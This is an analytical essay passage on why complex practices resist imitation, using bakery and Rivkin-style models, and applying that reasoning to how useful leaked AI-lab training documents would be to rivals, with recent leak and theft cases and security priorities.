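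A bakery with two choices, a hot or cool oven and a short or long bake, illustrates the reason. If the choices do not interact (*K* = 0), a baker who has both wrong can correct them one at a time. She tries the hot oven, keeps it because the bread improves, and then tries the short bake.

Now let the two choices interact, and score the loaves out of ten:

| | Short bake | Long bake |
|---|---|---|
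| Hot oven | 10 | 2 (burnt) |
| Cool oven | 3 (raw in the middle) | 7 |

The original bakery uses a hot oven and a short bake. A copier who gets both choices wrong makes a decent loaf that scores 7. If she changes only the oven, she burns the bread, and if she changes only the time, it comes out raw. If she tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help, she will stay at 7, a position researchers call a *local peak*. A copier who had only the time wrong would start with burnt bread but could fix it with a single change, so better information can help even when it's incomplete.

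Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, had already used a model of this kind to argue that complexity alone can stop rivals from matching a successful strategy, even one that everyone can see. His model left out the usual barriers, such as resources that a rival cannot obtain. When many choices interact, no known method can reliably find the best combination in a reasonable time as the number of choices grows. Companies that improve one thing at a time get stuck with poor combinations that no single change can improve, and companies that copy a leader suffer large penalties for small errors.

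A copier can also end up worse off than before. If a bakery that was content with its cool oven and long bake copies only the leader's hot oven, its score falls from 7 to 2. *Revisiting the imitation assumption* argues more generally that imitation makes a company more likely to catch up with the leader, but also more likely to do far worse than if it had never tried. One of the main influences on that risk is how much of the leader's practice the imitator can observe.

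### How copying errors add up

Real practices have far more than two choices, so even a careful copier will probably get something wrong. Suppose a practice has 200 choices and the copier gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a flawless copy is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 99.9 percent accuracy on each choice, the chance is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, so an improvement too small to notice on any one choice makes a flawless copy about six times as likely.

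However, a copy does not always need to be flawless. At 99 percent accuracy, a copy of 200 choices has two errors on average. If the choices do not interact, two errors do little harm, and a copier who can measure the result can find them by changing one choice at a time, which takes at most 200 tests. Someone with no information about the original could reach the best combination the same way, which is why simple practices are easy to imitate.

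If a copier has made two of 200 choices wrongly, and the practice works only when both are corrected, changing one choice at a time reveals nothing. The copier has to test pairs, and 200 choices make 19,900 pairs. At one test a day, testing each choice on its own would take less than seven months, but testing every pair would take more than 54 years.

A larger example shows why the insider's advantage peaks in the middle. It is much simpler than Rivkin's simulation, and the numbers are not his. Divide the 200 choices into equal groups, and suppose that a group works only if every choice in it is right. The copiers can see which groups work, and they can test one change at a time. They can therefore repair a group with one error but not a group with two or more. The insider gets each choice right 95 percent of the time and the outsider 90 percent. If *a* is a copier's accuracy and *g* is the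 number of choices in a group, then:

share of groups that end up working = *a*ᵍ + *g*(1 − *a*)*a*ᵍ⁻¹

The first term is the chance that a group has no errors, and the second is the chance that it has exactly one.

| Choices in each group | Insider's groups that work (%) | Outsider's groups that work (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 91.4 | 73.6 | 17.8 |
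| 25 | 64.2 | 27.1 | 37.1 |
| 40 | 39.9 | 8.0 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 25 choices in a group, the insider averages 1.25 errors per group and the outsider averages 2.5. The insider is often close enough to the original to fix those errors, while the outsider usually isn't. With all 200 choices in a single group, the insider makes about ten errors and the outsider about 20, and neither has a realistic chance of fixing them.

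The last row depends heavily on the insider's accuracy. If the insider got 99 percent of the choices right, the gap would be widest, at 88 points, with about 50 choices per group. Even with all 200 choices in one group, the insider would succeed about 40 percent of the time, and the outsider almost never. *Reproducing Knowledge* likewise reports that the level of complexity at which the gap is widest depends on how much better the owner's information is. Very intricate practices are therefore too hard for both owners and rivals to copy only if the owners' information is far from perfect.

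This may be part of what Intel gained from Copy Exactly. Its engineers copied even the pipes, which raised their accuracy on each choice. They also compared the two lines after every step, which split a long process into small groups of choices that they could check separately. An outsider can measure its own film after each step too, but without an original to compare with, it may not know what the measurement should be. It may not learn that something is wrong until the chip is finished.

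In the illustration, this kind of feedback matters even more than accuracy. If both copiers get 90 percent of the choices right, but the insider can check groups of 10 while the outsider can check only groups of 40, the insider ends up with 74 percent of its groups working and the outsider with 8 percent. An insider with no better documents than the outsider could therefore still copy far more successfully.

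Other researchers had noticed that *loosely coupled* organisations, whose parts affect each other only moderately, compete especially well. Rivkin's model also suggests a reason, which is that this moderate complexity may let owners copy their own organisations while preventing rivals from doing so.

The model shows that interactions could give insiders an advantage, but not that they do in chipmaking or franchising. That is hard to test, because counting the interactions in a practice would require much of the understanding that causal ambiguity rules out. Some evidence points to interactions, such as the finding that following more of the Mail Boxes Etc. plan helped most when a licensee already followed the rest. But real engineers are better at correcting errors than the simulated companies. An engineer who knows some physics can guess that a film is too thick because the chamber is too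 hot, and use that guess to change several settings together.

Imitators can also give up on matching the original exactly, an option that neither the model nor the illustration includes. *Intermediate Learning and the (Re)creation of Knowledge* (Barnard and Levin, 2013) studied four companies that introduced the same routine by imitation, and found that imitation combined features of replication, such as templates, with features of innovation. CXMT's staff appear to have worked this way when they kept Samsung's order of steps but adjusted the process to their own machines. In the bakery, this would be like finding a third oven setting that makes an equally good loaf.

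### What speeds transfer and what speeds imitation

Zander and Kogut studied manufacturing innovations from Swedish companies to find out what speeds up copying within a company and by its rivals. Their *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* starts from the dilemma that making know-how easy to communicate lets a company move it quickly to its own factories abroad, but may also help competitors imitate it.

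Transfers inside companies were faster when the manufacturing process was easy to codify and teach. Imitation by rivals depended on different factors. Rivals copied a product sooner if knowledge of how to make it was already common among competitors, and later if the innovator kept combining its capabilities in new ways to improve the product or the process.

Codification clearly helped insiders, but Zander and Kogut did not find it among the factors that determined imitation by outsiders. This suggests that a company can write down know-how for its own factories without making it much easier for competitors to copy, which makes the dilemma look less serious.

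The result is much weaker evidence about what happens when the documents leak. Zander and Kogut measured how easy a process was to codify, not whether a competitor had obtained the manual. A clear manual doesn't help a rival that doesn't have it, so codification could have no effect on ordinary imitation and a large effect on copying from stolen documents. Zander and Kogut also measured the time until a rival imitated the new product, and a rival can often make a similar product by a different method. For example, a chipmaker can sell memory chips without its competitor's recipe if it can develop its own.

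*Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003), a reprint of a 1993 article, reports a companion study of 35 Swedish innovations and 82 transfers. With so few innovations, the study was probably too small to detect a modest effect of codification on imitation.

The companion study examined when companies transferred a technology to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than to another party. It measured how easy each technology was to codify and teach, and how complex it was. Companies were more likely to keep a transfer in-house when the technology was harder to codify and teach. Kogut and Zander concluded that companies exist partly because they are better at transferring tacit knowledge internally than separate firms are at transferring it to each other.

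These companies tended to license out the technologies that were easy to codify and keep the harder ones in-house. If they had simply wanted to protect their secrets, we would expect the reverse, because a licensee could most easily absorb the codified technologies and become a competitor. Their choices are good evidence that experienced managers expected subsidiaries to learn faster, though not proof that subsidiaries did.

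These choices also distort simple comparisons of transfers within and between companies. If companies give subsidiaries the hardest technologies and license the easiest to outsiders, internal transfers may go no more smoothly on average than external ones, even though insiders are better at copying. In the same way, a hospital that takes the sickest patients may have a higher death rate than a worse hospital.

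### When an outsider is the better reader

Brown and Duguid argue that knowledge spreads among people who do the same kind of work, rather than within company boundaries. If so, being inside the company may not be what matters, and a competitor's engineers may understand a document better than the owner's staff in another department.

Brown and Duguid base this on an unusual reading of Polanyi. They treat tacit and explicit as two dimensions of all knowledge rather than two separate kinds, and argue that people can use the explicit part only if they already have the tacit part. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about chess. Someone who has learned the rules knows how each piece may move but not yet how to play, which people learn mainly by playing.

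On this view, the knowledge in a document spreads only to people who already share the practice it depends on. Brown and Duguid write that knowledge "runs on rails laid by practice". They distinguish a *community of practice*, a small group of people who work closely together, from a *network of practice*, a much larger group who do similar work but may never meet. Xerox's 24,000 repair technicians belonged to a network that also included technicians who repaired photocopiers for other companies. Members of a network can learn from each other's writing because they already have so much practice in common.

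An example from Xerox, where Brown worked, shows how know-how can fail to move between groups inside a company. Its research centre developed a new imaging technology and tried to hand it over to the engineers who would put it into production. The engineers compared test results for its main parts with the critical values they knew from other printers, and judged the parts inadequate. Trust between the groups collapsed, and they nearly abandoned the negotiations. The familiar values turned out to have little to do with how the new parts worked. Both groups had the same numbers, but the engineers interpreted them by the standards of a different technology.

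The head of Chaparral Steel said he could show visitors almost everything in his plant without giving anything away, because "they can't take it home with them". If Brown and Duguid are right, this is true of most visitors but less so of someone who runs a similar steel plant.

This account is more compatible with Rivkin's model than it first appears, because the replicator in the model does better by having better information, not by belonging to the same company. Ownership usually brings that information, since the owner can open its files, lend its engineers and let people inspect the running line. But if long experience lets a competitor understand 95 percent of a recipe while an inexperienced sister plant understands 90 percent, the competitor takes the replicator's place in the table of copying errors and the sister plant takes the outsider's.

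Zander and Kogut's results also support Brown and Duguid on this point, since rivals imitated sooner when manufacturing knowledge was already common among them. TSMC's experience in Arizona is at least consistent with Brown and Duguid's view, because early on it was short of local installers with the necessary know-how, rather than process engineers, who had trained in Taiwan.

Brown and Duguid acknowledge, however, that their approach tends to exaggerate the divisions inside a company. Groups that work together usually share some practices, and complete breakdowns between them are rare. Employees who move between groups can act as translators, and shared tools, schedules and documents help the groups coordinate. Moreover, both units in Szulanski's survey performed the same activity, so much of the difficulty arose between people whose work was broadly alike.

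A shared practice also doesn't replace access to the original. Experience at Samsung would have helped CXMT's recruits copy more accurately, but it wouldn't have given them the detailed feedback that Intel's engineers had.

Brown and Duguid argue that new methods spread less readily than findings that build on settled knowledge, even among scientists in the same field. The gravity wave detector was hard to copy even though the field's members shared their training and read the same journals. A group at the forefront of its field develops its own ways of working, which outsiders have not yet had a chance to learn. Competitors should therefore find a document about an established technique easier to use than one about a technique that only its inventors have practised.

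## What leaked AI documents would give a rival

An AI laboratory writes down a great deal about how it trains its models, including techniques that every competitor already uses and techniques that only their inventors have tried. A rival that obtained all of this material would probably find a few pages useful within weeks and struggle with much of the rest, so the damage from a leak depends heavily on which pages got out.

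### What the files contain

Some files hold the *training settings*, such as the size of each batch of text and how much the model's parameters change after each one. Others give the *data mixture*, the proportions of web pages, books, computer code and other material in the training data. Either can be short enough to fit on an index card.

Laboratories choose these values by experiment, mostly on models much smaller than the ones they plan to sell. In an *ablation*, for example, engineers leave out one ingredient and measure how much worse the model becomes. The results, reports on failed attempts and plans for future models can fill thousands of pages. Staff also discuss all this in internal chat, where they may explain things that nobody puts in a formal document.

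Leaked documents, unlike stolen weights, help only an organisation that intends to train a model and has the chips, data and engineers to do it. There are few such organisations, but they include the laboratory's strongest competitors.

### Leaks and thefts so far

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), which carries the New York Times' account, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023. According to Fortune (2024), it had not disclosed the breach publicly before the Times' account appeared in July 2024. There is no public evidence that a competitor used the material.

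The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from 2019 to 2023, produced a fuller record. Ding evaded Google's monitoring by copying text and diagrams from internal documents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, then moving them to his own computer. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 14,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 confidential files. The trial concerned 105 documents on how Google designs, builds and connects the specialised chips in its AI supercomputers, so they were mostly about computing equipment, not how to train a model.

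In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In a document he circulated that November, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September he sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the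 ruling on the espionage counts.

Zhisuan did develop a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but it is unclear whether Google's documents contributed to it. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents. The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan in October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It accused the company of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant theft of trade secrets, but this accusation is not a court finding.

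Outsiders did use what Anthropic leaked in March 2026. The company accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming tool, and so published about 500,000 lines of source code. The leak exposed the tool's full architecture, unreleased features and internal data on model performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic withdrew the code. Nolan (2026) reports that only days before this leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. However, Claude Code is a product built on top of a model, and its source code does not explain how Anthropic trains that model.

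A breach at the contractor Mercor may have come closer to exposing training methods. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In 2026 attackers got in through a tampered-with version of LiteLLM, a widely used free software tool. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests the breach may have exposed the methods behind several leading models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* is more cautious, because Mercor had not confirmed what the attackers took and OpenAI was still investigating whether they had reached its training data.

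In another case, xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from source code and other secrets that former xAI employees had taken to new jobs at OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026). She permanently dismissed a revised version in June.

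None of these incidents shows a rival using leaked documents to train a better model, but that is only weak evidence that it cannot happen. Successful thefts of AI methods may come to light less often than successful thefts of chip processes. A chipmaker that copies a process has to order the right machines, and other people notice. A training method of a few lines may leave no visible trace in the finished model, and a competitor could have thought of it independently.

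### Why a rival might struggle

Leaked documents don't cover changes made after they were copied. Intel's engineers kept its factories matched by making each change at all of them together, but a thief learns of later changes only if the access continues. Whoever copied OpenAI's forum in early 2023 got, at most, early ideas for the reasoning model that the company previewed in September 2024.

The thief also has nobody to ask about the notes, which engineers write for colleagues who know the abbreviations and can find out what "the usual fix" was. Dell's installers rated that kind of help far above their written guide. A rival can get some of this help by hiring, and the law gives it some freedom to do so. In the xAI case, the judge held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets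 Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Many methods depend on their owner's models, data and hardware. A setting that suits one model may make a larger one unstable. "Ten percent from dataset B" is useless without dataset B, and engineers have to rewrite code written for Google's own chips before it will run on Nvidia's. Ding's lawyers made a similar argument, comparing his documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and saying the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors relied on expert witnesses who said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process". Both claims could be true, because a company that saves years of design work still has to pay for the infrastructure.

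Causal ambiguity is also a problem, because researchers often know that a change helps without knowing why. Ablations reduce this ambiguity, and a rival who has the results learns which changes mattered. But ablations that remove one change at a time can miss that two changes work only together.

Finally, the thief can't be sure the files are right. An abandoned plan can look just like a current one, and a laboratory could plant false results. Unproven knowledge and unreliable sources were minor barriers to transfer in Szulanski's survey, but the recipients there could telephone the source and check.

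### Why AI methods may be easier to copy than chip processes

Lack of absorptive capacity was the largest barrier in Szulanski's survey, but a leading AI laboratory has plenty of it. Its engineers train similar models with similar tools, and many have worked for a competitor. They belong to the same "network of practice", as Brown and Duguid call it, and have a strong motive to learn.

Digital files can be copied exactly, so a second computer can run the same program with the same settings. A second fab, by contrast, can follow a recipe exactly and still have a chamber that is slightly too hot. Different chips may round numbers differently or break down in different ways, so the match isn't perfect, but a surprise like Intel's cooling hose is much less likely.

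Feedback can also be quick. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in how a model improves in pretraining as computation and data increase, so developers can roughly forecast the result of a large run. A rival can use the same patterns to test a leaked method with little computation. A model with a thirtieth of the parameters, trained on a thirtieth of the text, needs about 1/900 of the calculations. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took 16,000 chips 38 days, so a test at that smaller scale would take about 700 of the same chips one day.

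Some problems appear only at full size, and scaling laws forecast the results of pretraining, not of the later stages that have become more important. Caputo argues that developers are relying less on scale and more on other methods, such as letting a model reason before it answers. If so, knowing the method may become more valuable relative to owning the most chips, while scaling laws become less useful for checking a copy.

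A record of failures shortens a rival's search. Suppose a laboratory has 40 promising ideas and only one works. A rival that tests them in random order will need about 20 tests on average to find it. If a leaked report rules out 30 of the failures without identifying the idea that works, the rival will need only five or six. But an idea may have failed because the owner's model was too small at the time, and the rival will then wrongly discard it.

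### Secrets that are valuable but soon out of date

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that even very small leaks are worth worrying about. In March 2025 he said that American companies' algorithmic secrets include "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

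The argument is strong because so short a secret would be easy to memorise and take hardly any learning to use. A competent engineer could read it and start testing it the same day, without the owner's help. But Amodei gave no example, and he did not say whether $100 million was the cost of finding such a secret or the saving from using it. He was also asking the government to help protect companies like his, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

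The opposing view is that whatever an outsider sees is soon obsolete. Semafor's reporter gave this as one reason OpenAI was not more nervous about Microsoft's access. By the time a rival has understood a document and finished a training run based on it, the owner may have something better and other researchers may have published the same idea.

Some of Amodei's other remarks that evening support this view. He said better methods cut the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence by a factor of about four each year. He also said OpenAI made the first reasoning models and other companies, including his own, followed within about six months. Competitors apparently did not need a leak to catch up on that idea.

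The two positions are compatible. Suppose a secret makes a training run 10 percent cheaper. On a $1 billion run it saves $100 million. But if ordinary progress cuts costs fourfold every year, it cuts them by 10 percent in:

12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.9 months

The thief therefore gains $100 million and less than a month's lead. But if the effects of ten such secrets multiply, they cut the cost by about 65 percent, which is worth about nine months of ordinary progress.

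This calculation assumes that the rival improves as fast as the field. A slower rival would take longer to reach the same savings on its own, so the leak would save it more time. Obsolescence also protects much less against a hacker who stays inside the system and keeps reading.

### Which documents leak well

A few lines of code are valuable to a rival only if they work without the rest of the owner's system. For example, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters may improve almost any training process. A rival can add the rule to its own process, run a small test and keep it if the model improves.

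A complete training process is harder to use than an individual idea because engineers have tuned the data, the settings and the later stages to one another. As in Rivkin's model, a rival that already has a good process could make it worse by copying only part of another. Strong competitors will probably take individual ideas from a leak and leave most of the process alone.

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of material. The ratings are predictions and nobody has tested them.

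| Material | How easily a rival could use it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short change to a training method | Very easily | It works alone, and a small run can test it |
| Result showing which of two options is better | Very easily | The rival needs only the answer |
| Record of failed attempts | Easily | It saves search, though some failures may not apply at another scale |
| Plans for future models | Fairly easily | They point to promising directions but give few methods |
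| Data mixture | With difficulty | The rival needs similar data |
| Description of a full training process | With difficulty | Its parts depend on one another and on the owner's systems |
| Designs for chips and data centres | With great difficulty | Building them takes money and years |

The Claude Code leak suggests one exception. Claude Code was a large, integrated system, yet outsiders copied it at once because they had the program itself, not just a description. A rival that obtained all of a laboratory's training code, and had similar chips and data, might be able to run it before understanding it.

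### How many months a leak saves

A simple formula brings together the difficulty of using a document and its age:

months saved = *D* − *A* − *G*

*D* is the time from the document's date to when the rival would have found the method on its own. *G* is the document's age when the rival gets it, and *A* is how long the rival then takes to absorb it. An older document saves the rival less time because the rival has been working on the problem in the meantime. All the numbers in this table are invented.

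| Leaked material | *D* | *A* | *G* | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short change to a training method | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The same change in a year-old document | 9 | 1 | 12 | None |
| Record of failed attempts | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Full training process | 24 | 15 | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, the rival found the method by itself three months before the leak. The full process saves only one month more than the short change, even though it takes 15 times as long to absorb. It is also riskier. If absorbing it takes 21 months instead of 15, the rival saves nothing, whereas doubling the absorption time for the short change reduces the saving by only one month.

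*D* is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe how long a rival would have taken without the leak. The incidents don't help much, since none of them has a reliable figure for *A* either.

### AI agents as recipients

The recipients in earlier cases were people, who read slowly and get tired. An AI *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to work through a task, can search a huge set of files, write a program based on what it finds and run experiments. If agents do this well, a leak becomes easier to use.

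The leaks so far offer evidence of this only for ordinary software. After the Claude Code leak, programmers shared copies of the program and also used agents to rewrite it. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* claims that anyone with a subscription can now have an agent rebuild a program's logic overnight from its tests. At least one rewritten version was still online after Anthropic sent takedown notices against direct copies.

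The tests matter a lot because they let the agent check within seconds whether each part of its copy behaves like the original, much as Intel's engineers compared two production lines after every step. A training method rarely comes with such tests. The nearest equivalent is a log of measurements from the owner's runs, which would give a rival or its agents figures to compare with their own at each stage.

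Improving a training method also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running. If AI agents are better at building things than at choosing what to build, leaked documents would supply much of the judgement they lack by listing the ideas that worked for the laboratory, with measurements to prove it.

With the invented numbers, if agents halve only the time to absorb a document, a leak of the full training process saves the rival 13.5 months instead of 6, and a leak of the short change saves 5.5 instead of 5. But agents could also help the rival discover the methods without the leak. If they halve the discovery time too, the full process saves only 1.5 months and the short change only 1, because the rival needs the leak less and the document is as old as before.

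Agents therefore make leaks more valuable only if they speed up absorption more than discovery. The rewriting of Claude Code is evidence only about absorption, so it doesn't show which speedup is larger. Agents also lower only some of the barriers, since they can't supply missing chips or data.

### What to protect first

A laboratory with limited security staff should first protect its recent, short and separable ideas, along with the results that show they work. These are also the hardest to protect, because an employee can memorize a few lines of code. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up 5.6 terabytes, and a laboratory can watch for a transfer of that size.

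The main defence for such ideas is to tell fewer people. At Ding's trial, his lawyers argued that the documents he took weren't legally secret because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them. Such wide access would also make the documents easier to steal. But tighter limits would slow the laboratory's own work, because colleagues who cannot read each other's results will repeat each other's mistakes.

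Experiment logs, reports of failures and internal chat should come next. Chat can be more useful to a thief than polished documents, though companies may be tempted to guard it less closely. Staff ask and answer each other's questions in a forum like the one at OpenAI, so a stolen copy partly makes up for having nobody to ask. Complete training code deserves similar protection because a rival may be able to run it. The Mercor breach suggests that laboratories should apply the same rules to their suppliers, especially those that work for several competitors.

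If the aim is to protect a commercial lead, older descriptions of whole processes can be a lower priority. A rival may take so long to absorb them that the processes are no longer worth using, and that delay would be enough for the owner.

Stickiness is still a poor substitute for security, because the owner doesn't control how long it delays a rival. The rival can shorten the delay by hiring one former employee, running more experiments or buying better agents. CXMT needed seven years to turn Samsung's process into a product, but the product was still worth selling.

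The delay is also less reassuring if the worry is that somebody will build a dangerous system at all, because an old method still works after its owner has found a better one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list security for algorithmic secrets as an open research question separate from security for model weights. They raise it partly in the context of an international pause in frontier AI development. During a pause, a stolen document would go out of date much more slowly, and a rival would have the whole pause to work out how to use it.
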